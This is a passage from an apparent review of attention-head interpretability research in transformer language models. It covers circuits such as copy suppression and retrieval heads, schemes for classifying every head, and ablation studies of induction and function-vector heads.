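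Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict how the model would fail. If the model finds the answer by discarding repeated names, repeating "Mary" should confuse it. When they added sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7 to 23 percent. Adding another "John" instead lowered it to 0.4 percent. But the model still got most of the prompts with a second "Mary" right, and discarding repeated names doesn't explain how, because both names were repeated. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) notes that few circuit studies have tested prompts outside the format used to find the circuit.

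Software can now automate much of circuit tracing. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) ran an automated method on this task in both GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B. In Llama, circuits that specified token positions performed better than those that didn't. Other researchers have looked for the circuit in Pythia models. The original circuit is still a useful test case because its heads already have published roles. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) used it for that reason to test an account of self-repair that it had developed on other tasks.

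### From negative name-movers to copy suppression

Wang and colleagues described what the negative name-movers did only in sentences about people giving things to each other. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one of these heads, head 7 in layer 10 (10.7), on ordinary web text. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because the word has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression.

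They tested for it in the head's weights. For 85 percent of the tokens in the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits the OV circuit lowered most. For the QK circuit, they built queries from the vector that represents a prediction of each token, and in 96 percent of cases the best-matching key belonged to the same token. The head therefore attends to earlier copies of the token the model is predicting, whereas an induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one.

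To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else it does. The reduced head could only lower the logits of earlier tokens that the model was already predicting strongly. They compared this with mean ablation of the head's direct effect on the output:

effect explained = 1 − D_reduced / D_ablated

Each D is the average KL divergence between the altered predictions and the originals, a measure of difference that is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. The result was 76.9 percent, which means the reduced head changed the model's predictions less than a quarter as much as ablation did. Because this test covers ordinary text as a whole, it supports a much broader claim about the head than the indirect-object experiments could.

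Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small acts as a negative name-mover because it more generally suppresses predicted tokens that already appear in the prompt. Once the name-movers have predicted "Mary", head 10.7 finds "Mary" in the prompt and suppresses that prediction. On repeated random tokens, where induction heads predict the next token, it suppresses that token. Olsson and colleagues had noticed heads that did this in larger models, and McDougall and colleagues call them anti-induction heads. Head 10.7 scored highest of any head in GPT-2 small on both the anti-induction test and the name test, and the two scores were strongly correlated across heads in several models. "Negative name-mover" and "anti-induction head" therefore largely describe the same function, which different researchers saw in different tasks.

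Copy suppression also helps explain why removing the name-movers did so little damage. Without them, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 percent of this self-repair to the two negative heads. Backup heads instead compensate by attending more to "Mary" when the name-movers are missing.

The mechanism is less certain in other models. The QK test in GPT-2 Medium picked out two of the three heads that worked most strongly against the right name, and the Pythia models showed weaker copy suppression. It is also unclear why such heads form. Removing head 10.7's direct effect changed GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident, as the hedging theory predicts, but McDougall and colleagues point out that this could be a side effect.

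### The same heads in another task

If every task had its own circuit, head types would be of little use beyond the tasks in which they were found. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested whether circuits are shared, using two tasks that look different but might need similar steps. The prompt for one task gives a worked example to show the format, then lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter and asks for the colour of the pencil.

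GPT-2 small did poorly on the colour task, so Merullo and colleagues used GPT-2 Medium. They first traced the indirect-object task there and found all the same kinds of head, but the negative head attended only to the second "John" instead of to all the names, so here it helped the right answer. It was also the most important head for the logit difference.

In the colour task, duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "pencil" has appeared before, and mover heads copy a colour to the output. The middle step differs from that of the indirect-object task, where S-inhibition heads steer the movers away from one of the names. In the colour task, content-gatherer heads steer them towards the object the question is about. Of the 32 heads that belonged to either circuit, 25 belonged to both. Three S-inhibition heads and a negative head belonged only to the indirect-object circuit, and three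 content-gatherers belonged only to the colour circuit.

The model always answered with one of the three listed colours but was right only 49.6 percent of the time. Its S-inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7 percent. Changing only the S-inhibition heads raised it to 81.5 percent.

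The intervention shows that the mover heads respond to S-inhibition heads in much the same way for colours as for names. The mover heads attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right one roughly tripled. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the overlap in heads, because two circuits could contain the same heads and use them differently. The intervention depends on knowing the right answer, so it can't be used to improve the model.

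In contrast to their own result, Merullo and colleagues point out that a published GPT-2 small circuit for predicting a number greater than an earlier one has almost no overlap with the indirect-object circuit. They had also chosen the colour task because it seemed likely to need steps similar to those in the indirect-object task. The 78 percent overlap counts only the top 2 percent of heads at each stage, and they acknowledge that they have no exact way to measure overlap.

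### Successor heads

Researchers can also start from a head's output behaviour and look for it in many models. *Successor Heads* did this for heads that promote the next item in a series. The model's first MLP converts "Monday" into an internal representation, and the head's OV circuit maps that representation to a vector that raises the logit of "Tuesday".

The test uses eight series, including numbers, letters, days and months. For each item, the researchers calculated what the head would write if it attended only to that item. The head passes if the next item gets a higher logit than every other item in the series. To count as a successor head, it must pass for more than half of all the items. Numerals from 1 to 200 make up about two-thirds of the items, so a head could qualify without handling days or months. The test measures what a head would write but not where it attends, which is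 the reverse of the induction score.

The researchers found successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. They found none in GPT-2 Large, although smaller models had them. Successor heads also did not appear in the kind of abrupt phase change that Olsson and colleagues saw for induction heads.

The strongest successor head in Pythia-1.4B scored eight times as high as the next-best head. Its input contained features for the last digit of an item's place in its series, so "2", "32", "February" and "second" shared a feature. Subtracting the feature for 5 from the representation of "fifth" and adding the feature for 7 made the head promote "eighth". This arithmetic did not work for days or letters. Similar features appeared in Pythia-2.8B and in a Stanford-trained model with the GPT-2 Medium architecture, which suggests that successor heads in different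 models also represent their input in similar ways.

To see what the head does in ordinary text, the researchers ablated its direct effect in 128 random passages. Succession accounted for 38.2 percent of the head's reduction in loss, more than any other behaviour they identified. In a separate test on 64 numbered lists, this head always contributed more than any other to predicting the right number.

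### Retrieval heads

The heads that copy facts out of long documents have had the most practical use. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a short sentence, the needle, in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked a question that only the needle could answer. As the model wrote its answer, they checked which token each head attended to most. A head gets credit when that token is in the needle and is the same as the token the model is writing:

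retrieval score = needle tokens the head copied / all needle tokens

A head that copies 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's score over about 600 tests per model and called it a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1.

An induction head can also score well on this test. Once the model has written "Dolores", a head that attends to whatever followed "Dolores" in the needle will attend to "Park", the next token to write. Wu and colleagues distinguish the two types by function, saying that retrieval heads redirect information according to the context. The score can distinguish them at the start of the answer, when there is no partial copy to continue, but not always after that.

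In the Llama-2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families, 3 to 6 percent of heads qualified as retrieval heads. When Wu and colleagues disabled the 50 highest-scoring heads, every model's score on the needle test fell below 50 out of 100. The models still wrote fluently but invented answers or left out details. Disabling 50 random heads did much less damage. Disabling retrieval heads also hurt step-by-step reasoning, where a model must refer back to the question, but had little effect when the model answered directly from memory.

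Retrieval scores correlated above 0.8 between base models and further-trained versions of them, so the same heads kept the role. Between model families the correlation was below 0.1, which Wu and colleagues attribute to differences in training. But head numbers are arbitrary, so comparing heads by position would give a low correlation even if two families had equivalent retrieval heads.

These experiments used English text and models that are now several generations old. Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, repeated the needle test in English, Chinese, German, Swahili and Afrikaans:

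| Model | Retrieval heads in any language | Shared by all five | In one language only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 203 of 784 heads | 57.6% | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 183 of 1,024 heads | 45.9% | 12.0% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 212 of 1,024 heads | 41.5% | 25.9% |

The totals look far higher than those of Wu and colleagues mainly because Patel and colleagues set the threshold at 0.01 instead of 0.1. The sharing percentages also depend on which languages they tested. The shared fraction fell when they used seven languages for Qwen, as it tends to when a head must qualify in more languages.

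Patel and colleagues then put the needle in one language and asked for the answer in another. They gave a separate score to heads that attended to the matching foreign word, and called the high scorers retrieval-transition heads. These resemble the translation head that Olsson and colleagues found in 2022. In Qwen, the top 15 retrieval heads and the top 15 retrieval-transition heads for English shared only two heads. The transition heads were mostly in the middle layers, while many of the strongest retrieval heads were near the end.

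Disabling the top 25 transition heads in Llama lowered accuracy on two reasoning benchmarks by an average of 37.3 points, compared with 19.5 for the top 25 retrieval heads. Accuracy on English maths problems fell from 73.2 to 3.6 percent, even though the problems needed no translation. The model may use these heads to turn language-neutral concepts into words, as Patel and colleagues suggest. But the damage may be less specific. In Qwen, disabling the transition heads often produced repetitive or incoherent text, and a model that can't write coherently will fail many tasks for reasons unrelated to retrieval. The team ran these experiments only on Qwen and Llama.

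*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that a score based on exact copying can miss retrieval heads that find relevant passages for the model to paraphrase or reason about. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) uses retrieval heads as a training target. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) describes a way to save memory by keeping the full context only for retrieval heads, while the other heads see mostly nearby tokens. Patel and colleagues warn that such methods could discard the heads that multilingual reasoning needs.

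Architecture also affects how common retrieval heads appear to be. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) compared models that split a fixed attention budget into either a few wide heads or many narrow ones. The models had similar numbers of retrieval heads, so these made up a larger share of the total in models with fewer heads.

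## Sorting every head in a model into types

Circuit tracing labels only the heads that matter for one task. In GPT-2 small, the indirect-object circuit has 26 heads, which leaves 118 without a label. Several researchers have tried to label every head, which would let them compare whole models and not just chosen circuits. Some classify heads by their attention patterns, while others use weights, ablations or the kind of question the model is answering, so the same head can end up in quite different categories.

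### Scoring attention in BERT

Much of the early work concerned BERT, a Google model that reads text in both directions. In *The heads hypothesis*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) reviewed this work and found that each group had its own rules for classifying heads. Voita and colleagues called a head local if its strongest attention went to a neighbouring token at least 90 percent of the time. For syntactic heads, which might link a verb to its object, they required 10 percent better accuracy than a rule based on position alone. Kovaleva and colleagues instead trained an image classifier on pictures of attention patterns.

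Pande and colleagues replaced these rules with a single score. For each role, they listed the tokens that a head with that role should attend to. A local head should attend to nearby tokens, a syntactic head to grammatically related ones, and a block head to tokens in the same sentence. A delimiter head should attend to the special markers that BERT's input format adds at the start of the input and after each sentence. The score is

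score = average attention per target token / average attention per token in the whole input

A head that spreads its attention evenly has a delimiter score of 1. Suppose an input has 20 tokens, two of which are markers, and a head puts 40 percent of its attention on those two. That is 20 percent per marker, compared with 5 percent for the average token, so its score is 4.

A head needed an average score above 3 to be assigned a role. Because scores vary between inputs and a few extreme inputs can pull up the average, Pande and colleagues added a significance test. They show a head that passed the threshold but failed the test. As a hypothetical example, a head might average 3.2 over 1,000 inputs with a standard deviation of 6. Its standard error would be 6/√1000, or 0.19, so its average would be about one standard error above 3. If the true average were 3, a result this high would occur about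 15 percent of the time.

The test rarely changed the outcome. An average above 3 can fail the test only when the p-value is between 0.05 and 0.5, and just 1.8 percent of all p-values were even in the wider range of 0.05 to 0.95. The threshold probably matters more. Pande and colleagues chose 3 partly because the mean score over all heads, roles and inputs was about 2.8, and 3 is the next whole number.

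A head can have several roles. In versions of BERT adapted to four language tasks, an average of 73 percent of heads were delimiter heads, and only 9 percent had no role. About 71 percent of syntactic heads were also local. This overlap is partly due to English word order. An adjective usually stands next to its noun, so a head that attends to the next token will often attend to the grammatically related word too.

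### Xu's three-step recipe

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, uses a similar ratio for models that predict the next token, as the second step of a three-step recipe.

The first step finds heads whose output depends on the text, without deciding what they do. Xu runs 2,000 test sequences through each training snapshot and collects a head's output at one position. If the head writes nearly the same vector every time, the outputs lie along a single direction. If it responds to content, they spread over many directions. When pᵢ is the share of the total squared size along direction i, the effective number of directions is

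PR = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Two equally strong directions give a PR of 2, and a 90–10 split gives about 1.4. Xu then sums PR − 1 over all of training, which favours heads that stay responsive. Ranking heads by how much their PR changes does not work in Pythia, because first-layer heads start with a PR near 60, since random attention mixes many tokens, and later fall to between 2 and 30.

In the second step, Xu measures attention to six kinds of target:

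- the token after an earlier copy of the current one (induction)
- the previous token
- an earlier copy of the current token (duplicate-token)
- the first token
- the current token itself
- the tokens two to five places back (local)

Each score is the ratio of a head's attention on the target to its attention on other positions. A head gets the label with the highest ratio if that ratio is at least 30. It counts as part of the induction circuit if its induction ratio is at least 50, and as part of the previous-token circuit if its previous-token ratio is at least 100.

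Xu's written formula uses evenly spread attention as the baseline, which would cap the ratio at about 255 in a 256-token sequence. But three of the models each had a previous-token head with a ratio above 23,000, so the baseline for the reported ratios must be the head's actual attention to other positions, which can be almost zero. If a head spreads the rest of its attention evenly, a ratio of 30 means that about a tenth of its attention is on the target.

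The labels depend somewhat on the position in the sequence at which heads are measured. Xu labelled the heads of a 124-million-parameter model at the last position of each sequence, then again at four earlier positions. Just under 80 percent of the current-token and previous-token heads kept their label at all five positions.

In the third step, ablation, Xu zeroes the selected heads and compares the effect with that of removing equally many random heads from the same layers. In the 124-million-parameter model, removing the six heads with the strongest spectral signal lowered accuracy on an induction test from 16.1 to 0.85 percent, while removing random heads lowered it to 10.6 percent. Only three of the six were induction heads, and removing any one of them lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. The other three attended to the previous token, and removing any one of those lowered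 accuracy by at most 1 point.

Matching the layers makes this a better control than choosing heads from anywhere in the model, but most of Xu's comparisons use a single random draw, which can be misleading. In Pythia 1B, where normal accuracy was 4 percent, eight further draws of random heads gave accuracies from 0.65 to 28.3 percent.

### How attention sinks hide other functions

Attention sinks are a problem for any scheme that gives each head one label, because a sink can take most of a head's attention while the head uses the rest for something else. For example, a head in a 256-token sequence might put 70 percent of its attention on the first token, 15 percent on the induction target, and the last 15 percent evenly across the other 254 positions. Its first-token ratio would be about 1,185 and its induction ratio 254. Xu's rule would label it a first-token head, although its induction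 ratio is five times the circuit threshold. Since sinks often have small value vectors, the label may describe the part of the head's attention that contributes least to the head's output.

In Pythia 410M, the one-label rule found only one induction head among the 80 heads with the strongest spectral signal. Xu instead searched the whole model for heads with induction ratios of at least 50, ignoring all other ratios, and found 11. Removing all 11 lowered induction accuracy from 3.7 percent to zero, while removing three heads selected earlier had left it at 0.85 percent. The starting accuracy was so low that the full drop amounts to 74 of 2,000 sequences. One of the 11 had a first-token ratio of 287 and an induction ratio of 124, and removing it alone cut accuracy by half.

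In three models with about a billion active parameters, 54 to 78 percent of heads received the first-token label. This resembles the large share of delimiter heads in BERT, but Pande and colleagues allowed those heads to have other roles too. A separate yes-or-no test for each type is safer for comparing models than one label per head. With only one label per head, a model with stronger sinks could appear to have fewer induction heads even if its induction circuit were just as large.

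### Is a fixed share of heads specialised?

Xu reports that 17 to 19 percent of heads do identifiable specialised work, whatever the size of the model. If true, this would be a striking regularity. The figure comes from labelling only the heads with the strongest spectral signal:

| Model | Labelled heads among those examined | Share of those examined | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 124M | 28 of 30 | 93% | 19.4% of 144 |
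| Pythia 160M | 27 of 30 | 90% | 18.8% of 144 |
| Pythia 410M | 65 of 80 | 81% | 16.9% of 384 |

Xu examined 20.8 percent of the heads in each model, so the labelled share of all heads could not have been higher than that. If 82 to 91 percent of the examined heads in a model received a label, that share would be between 17 and 19 percent. The table therefore shows that most heads with a strong signal fit one of the six classes, but it does not show how many specialised heads there are, because the count leaves out the other four-fifths of each model. In Pythia 410M, eight of the 11 induction heads were outside the 30 heads with the strongest signal.

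Xu thinks the cutoff reflects something real, partly because the ranked signal levels off at a similar point in all three models, after 16 to 21 percent of the heads. This suggests that the signal is distributed similarly in each model, but a head ranked below that point may still be specialised.

The other reason is a separate count based on a noise floor. Xu measured attention to randomly chosen positions and counted the heads whose induction ratio was higher than 99 percent of those measurements. In Pythia 160M, 18.1 percent of heads met this threshold, and in Pythia 410M, 18.5 percent did. These percentages happen to be close to the original figure, but they count heads with above-chance induction attention, whereas the original figure counts heads in any of six classes.

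The agreement also disappears in the larger models, so the evidence does not show that the fraction is constant across models. The same count gave 25.8 percent in Pythia 1B, 4.7 percent in OLMo 1B and 27.3 percent in OLMoE. Xu accepts that the share is not universal and limits the claim to models of the same family and similar scale. Xu describes the original range of sizes as eightfold, but the three models in the table differ by a factor of only 3.3.

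### Reading operations from the weights

Attention patterns show where a head looks but not what it writes. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, took the opposite approach with a method called MAPS, which uses only the OV circuit and does not run the model. For each head they calculate the table that links attended tokens to logits:

M = E · W_V W_O · U

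E and U are the embedding and unembedding matrices, and each row of M covers one attended token.

Elhelo and Geva then test the head on lists of word pairs, such as France and Paris or Egypt and Cairo for the relation between countries and capitals. The head's score is the share of pairs in which the second word is among the k tokens that the head promotes most for the first word. For most relations k is 10, or 25 in Llama models, which have a larger vocabulary. A head counts as implementing the relation if it scores at least 15 percent. With 40 countries, it would need only six capitals in the top ten. They chose this threshold partly by comparison with randomly initialised heads.

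The study tested 20 relations in six models, from GPT-2 XL to Llama-3.1 70B. The relations included copying a name, giving a word's first letter, forming the past tense and translating from English into French. To check its scores, the study ran the models on short prompts and measured what each head promoted. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation between the scores and these measurements was 0.95 for copying names but only about 0.45 for matching a work to its location. For giving a word's last letter, the correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.36 when the head could attend to the whole prompt instead of just the word.

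Ablation supported the method more strongly. In Pythia 12B, removing the heads that scored highest for capitals lowered accuracy on capitals from 97 percent to zero, while removing random heads left it at 95 percent. Removing the capital heads did not harm performance on other tasks. Some relations were less separable. For example, removing the heads for comparatives, such as "bigger", also lowered accuracy on other tasks from 92 to 63 percent. These ablations removed up to 150 heads, including some below the 15 percent threshold, so they support the ranking of heads more than the threshold.

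MAPS identified known name-movers and also found 25 more heads in GPT-2 Small, and 46 in GPT-2 Medium, that could do similar operations. These extra heads might serve tasks that nobody has traced, or they might seldom attend to the relevant words. The weights in M don't show which explanation is right because they leave out the QK circuit. For the same reason, an induction head and a name-mover could both appear simply as copying heads.

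Between 11 and 38 percent of the labelled heads implemented relations in more than one category, such as translation and grammar. The share was generally lower in larger models, except that Llama-3.1 8B had the same 11 percent as the 70B version. Elhelo and Geva suggest that grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, might explain this exception. Heads in the same group often implemented the same relation, so the number of heads per relation partly reflects the architecture.

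A fixed list of relations misses any operation that isn't on it. Elhelo and Geva therefore also took the 30 tokens that each head's weights amplified most, listed the five tokens that each one promoted, and asked GPT-4o to describe the lists. It reported a pattern for 62 percent of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. One head, for example, mapped units of time to longer ones, such as day to month and month to year. In 80 percent of the cases that people checked, they agreed with GPT-4o about whether a pattern was present. GPT-4o reported patterns for a much smaller share of heads in early layers, where heads often write information for later layers rather than for the output vocabulary.

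### A label for all 16 heads of a small model

Labelling every head is easier in a tiny model. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, did so for a model with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. (This is a different Wang from the one who led the indirect-object study.)

They first used attention scores to identify two previous-token heads and two induction heads. They also mean-ablated each head and collected the 1,000 tokens, out of 100,000 text samples, whose predictions worsened most. A program compared each case with four patterns in a fixed order: induction, matching brackets (including quotation marks and pairs such as "neither … nor"), phrases with gaps, and unbroken phrases. They labeled each head by the pattern that explained the most cases and checked the labels by hand.

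The final list has two previous-token heads, one head that attends to the current token, two induction heads and 11 "multigram" heads, which help predict memorised phrases. Three of the multigram heads specialise in brackets. The program explained 98 percent of the cases for one of these three, 43 percent for another and 23 percent for the third, whose label relies heavily on manual inspection.

"Multigram" is also the label for every head that does not fit another type, and more than two-thirds of the model's heads have this label. They include heads for dates, prices, proper names and news phrases. A larger model may have fewer multigram heads, since its MLPs can also memorise phrases.

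A separate measurement supports the main types. Wang and colleagues estimated how much information each head's weights hold by randomly perturbing them throughout training and measuring how much the loss increased. When an algorithm grouped heads by how this estimate changed over training, the groups matched the types. The final estimates also made sense. Multigram heads that had memorised more phrases scored higher, while induction heads scored low because a short rule describes them. The method also distinguished the two induction heads. Their estimates were nearly equal on general text, but one head's was much higher on code, and ablating that head mainly hurt the prediction of repeated punctuation and symbols.

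The labels describe the heads only at the end of training. At an earlier snapshot, the first-layer bracket head helped predict a different set of phrases. It later began passing information to a second-layer bracket head, which depended on that information for nested brackets but not for simple ones.

### Human reasoning as a source of labels

Other schemes start with categories from psychology. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Heads of Large Language Models*, surveyed published head types and sorted them into four stages of problem solving:

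- *Knowledge recalling* includes heads that retrieve facts stored in the model's weights.
- *In-context identification* includes previous-token, duplicate-token, retrieval and name-mover heads.
- *Latent reasoning* includes induction, successor and inhibition heads.
- *Expression preparation* includes heads that strengthen the chosen answer.

This scheme is more useful for organising papers than for classifying an unknown head, because it offers no score or threshold. It also puts the two halves of the induction circuit in different stages, which is defensible because a previous-token head gathers information and an induction head uses it. The placement of name-movers is harder to defend. The scheme puts them in the second stage and inhibition heads in the third, but in the indirect-object circuit the name-movers act after the inhibition heads. Zheng and colleagues allow models to move back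 and forth between stages, which makes the scheme fit almost any order. Their account of the indirect-object task also adds subject, relation and amplification heads, none of which is among the seven groups in the original circuit.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Mirrors*, tried to match attention heads to human reasoning functions. They used GPT-4o to break 570 questions into 3,402 smaller ones and to assign each smaller question to one of eight functions, such as retrieval, knowledge recall, mathematical calculation or decision-making. Human annotators checked the results. As a model answered each smaller question, the researchers recorded every head's output at the five most important tokens of the answer. They trained a classifier to predict the function from these outputs and measured how much each head contributed to the prediction. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this method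 selected 59 heads for calculation and 139 for inference.

A classifier can succeed without finding heads that perform the function. Calculation questions contain more numbers, so a head that only carries information about numbers could help the classifier recognise them. Ma and colleagues therefore suppressed the selected heads and counted how many answers stayed similar to the originals. For retrieval questions in the same Llama model, 8 percent of answers stayed similar, compared with 85 percent when they suppressed the same number of random heads. The difference is large, but unlike Xu, they did not describe matching the random heads by layer.

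The results were less consistent for other functions. In Llama-3.2-3B, suppressing the calculation heads left 80 percent of answers to calculation questions similar to the originals, while suppressing random heads left only 70 percent similar. The labels were also not always specific to one function. In Llama-3.1-8B, 38 percent of knowledge-recall answers stayed similar without the recall heads, but only 33 percent did without the retrieval heads. However, removing the recall heads did more damage than removing the retrieval heads on a second measure of similarity, and in the same test on Qwen3-8B.

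Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they assume one function per head and per question, although a head or a question may involve several. The evidence supports the claim that some heads matter more for certain kinds of question, but gives much weaker support to the idea that heads fall into the same separate categories as human reasoning functions.

### Ranking heads without labels

If head types are more than a researcher's choice of categories, a method that doesn't use those categories should still pick them out. Adler and colleagues test this by ranking all 144 heads in GPT-2 according to how far each head's output departs from what its average attention would predict. This ranking first averages each head's output over all occurrences of the same current token, unlike their comparison that placed induction heads low on ordinary text.

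Averaging over many contexts cancels out some errors in the prediction. In one sentence, a previous-token head might attend only to "New" from "York", while the prediction spreads attention over several words. But over thousands of sentences, the head's average output depends on which words usually come before "York", which the prediction approximates well. Previous-token heads therefore rank low, as do duplicate-token heads.

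The top 20 included three heads with induction scores of at least 0.90, ranked 9th, 15th and 17th, and five name-movers or backup name-movers. The ranking thus separates two parts of the induction circuit without using a task or a label. Adler and colleagues suggest this is because the first part applies the same rule at every position in the text, while the second part's output depends on what the text contains.

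The ranking is a poor way to find induction heads. Five of the top seven heads mainly carry information about position, and another known induction head, head 1 in layer 5, was not in the top 20. Researchers still had to name the heads afterwards, using published circuits or their own inspection. They gave four of the top 20 a new label, "content mover". For one of these, the output pointed to the document's topic in all eight of its strongest examples. They found no clear function for three heads.

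Similar evidence comes from Pythia 160M. The ranking had no significant correlation with the heads' induction scores early in training. The correlation rose to 0.71 around the time induction heads form, then declined as other context-dependent heads developed. Adler and colleagues also repeated the survey on Gemma 2 2B and found some of the same mechanisms, but nobody has a comparable catalogue of that model's heads to check the results against.

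### The same heads under different schemes

The table applies five of these schemes to familiar head types. Some entries are inferred from a scheme's definitions because the scheme was not tested on every type. The table omits the labels of Ma and colleagues because they depend on the kind of question and cannot be determined from a head's attention pattern and output.

| Head type | Pande and colleagues | Xu | Elhelo and Geva | Zheng and colleagues | Adler and colleagues |
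|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | no matching role | induction, or first-token if a sink dominates | copying | latent reasoning | three in the top 20 |
| Previous-token | local | previous-token | no matching relation | in-context identification | four near the bottom |
| Duplicate-token | no matching role | duplicate-token | no matching relation | in-context identification | four near the bottom |
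| Name-mover | no matching role | no standard class | name copying | in-context identification | five in the top 20, including backups |

As a result, each method can detect differences between two models that the other would miss. Xu's attention ratios could show that one model lacks previous-token heads, while the 20 relations in MAPS would show a difference in what the name-movers copy, which Xu's six classes don't capture.

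## Removing heads: what induction heads contribute

A head type can appear in every model and still contribute little to any of them. Olsson and colleagues were the first to ablate induction heads. They ran more than 50,000 head ablations across many points in training and measured how the token-loss difference changed. In small attention-only models, almost all of that difference came from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training.

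They trusted the evidence less for small models with MLPs, where a head and an MLP may improve a prediction only by working together. Removing the head then eliminates the whole improvement, even though the head supplied only part of it. They did not ablate their largest models, so their case for those models rested on shared timing and on examples of heads that match earlier text loosely. Researchers have since ablated much larger models, but mostly to measure the effect on few-shot accuracy, and their results seem to conflict.

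### Pattern recognition in larger models

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) studied Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads, and InternLM2-20B, which has 2,304. They ranked the heads by prefix-matching score, without a copying test, and removed the top 1 percent and then the top 3 percent (about 10 and 31 heads in Llama). They removed each head by replacing its output with its average on ordinary English text. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

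Most of their tasks use meaningless labels, so the model has to learn from the examples in the prompt. In the letter tasks, "Foo" marks sequences with a certain pattern and "Bar" marks random ones. The pattern is an alternation such as X H X H (repetition), a letter followed by three copies of another (recursion), or a sequence that reads the same in both directions (centre-embedding). In the word tasks, the label depends on the categories of two paired words. For example, a fruit paired with an animal might be "Foo", while a piece of furniture paired with a profession is "Bar".

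The table shows each intact model's accuracy in percent, followed by the percentage points it lost when Crosbie and Shutova removed 1 or 3 percent of its heads, with negative values for gains. Prompts had 10 examples, or 20 for the tasks with four labels.

| Task | Llama, intact | Induction heads (1% / 3%) | Random heads (1% / 3%) | InternLM2, intact | Induction heads (1% / 3%) | Random heads (1% / 3%) |
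|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 91.3 | 31.6 / 39.8 | 5.4 / 11.6 | 88.1 | 14.7 / 15.6 | 1.2 / 4.0 |
| Recursion | 91.5 | 23.6 / 38.6 | 5.0 / 6.9 | 88.5 | 18.2 / 21.0 | 1.4 / 3.4 |
| Centre-embedding | 80.4 | 27.4 / 29.7 | 5.8 / 8.9 | 75.3 | 15.2 / 15.1 | 1.0 / 4.6 |
| Word pairs 1, two labels | 99.4 | 3.2 / 30.0 | 0.1 / 1.1 | 95.6 | 5.6 / 6.5 | 1.0 / −0.7 |
| Word pairs 2, two labels | 99.4 | 4.5 / 32.2 | 0.6 / 1.7 | 99.0 | 0.9 / 4.9 | 0.0 / 0.3 |
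| Word pairs 1, four labels | 78.3 | 23.1 / 37.5 | 1.8 / 6.9 | 77.3 | 9.4 / 36.0 | 0.5 / 4.2 |
| Word pairs 2, four labels | 81.3 | 25.4 / 39.0 | 5.3 / 12.7 | 80.4 | 2.1 / 25.6 | 1.0 / 5.8 |

Guessing would give 50 percent with two labels, so Llama could barely do the letter tasks without 3 percent of its heads. A smaller ablation can easily look harmless, as the two-label word pairs show. With ten examples, removing 1 percent of Llama's heads lowered accuracy on the first set by only 3.2 points. With five examples, where the intact model scored 83.1 percent, the same removal lowered accuracy by 11 points. The easier ten-example prompt probably gave the model enough extra evidence to mask the damage.

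For ordinary language tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much a model gained from ten examples compared with none. When the task was to judge whether sentences are subjective, removing induction heads that made up 1 percent of Llama's heads cut this gain by 63.8 percent, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8 percent. In sentiment analysis, removing the induction heads cut the gain by 113 percent, so the model did worse with ten examples than with none. But in hate speech detection, removing them had no more effect than removing random heads.

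The researchers also left the heads in place and blocked only the attention that induction would produce, such as attention from a colon to whatever followed earlier colons. This usually did somewhat less damage than removing the heads in Llama, but more in InternLM2. Blocking this attention in 3 percent of InternLM2's heads lowered its score on the repetition task by 26.9 points, compared with 15.6 points when those heads were removed. This may be because a blocked head still attends to other tokens and can output something misleading, while a removed head's output is replaced with a neutral average.

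This is good evidence that the attention itself matters. But the tokens that followed earlier colons are the labels, so the block stops these heads from carrying information from any label to the final colon. A head that used the labels to work out the task without copying them would also fail. Crosbie and Shutova accept that mechanisms besides induction may contribute.

### Function-vector heads

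The main rival explanation involves function vectors, which are compact encodings of tasks. Researchers can take a function vector from one set of prompts and add it to a model's activations on another. For example, adding the vector for antonyms can make a model produce an antonym when the prompt contains no examples of antonyms. Function-vector heads are the heads whose outputs carry these encodings.

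Yin and Steinhardt compared them with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven from Pythia, four from GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. To find function-vector heads, they used a method developed by Eric Todd and colleagues:

1. Run the model on prompts with ten correct examples of a task, and average each head's output.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
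3. On the shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from the first step, and measure how much the right answer gains.

The score is

score = P(answer | shuffled prompt, head replaced) − P(answer | shuffled prompt)

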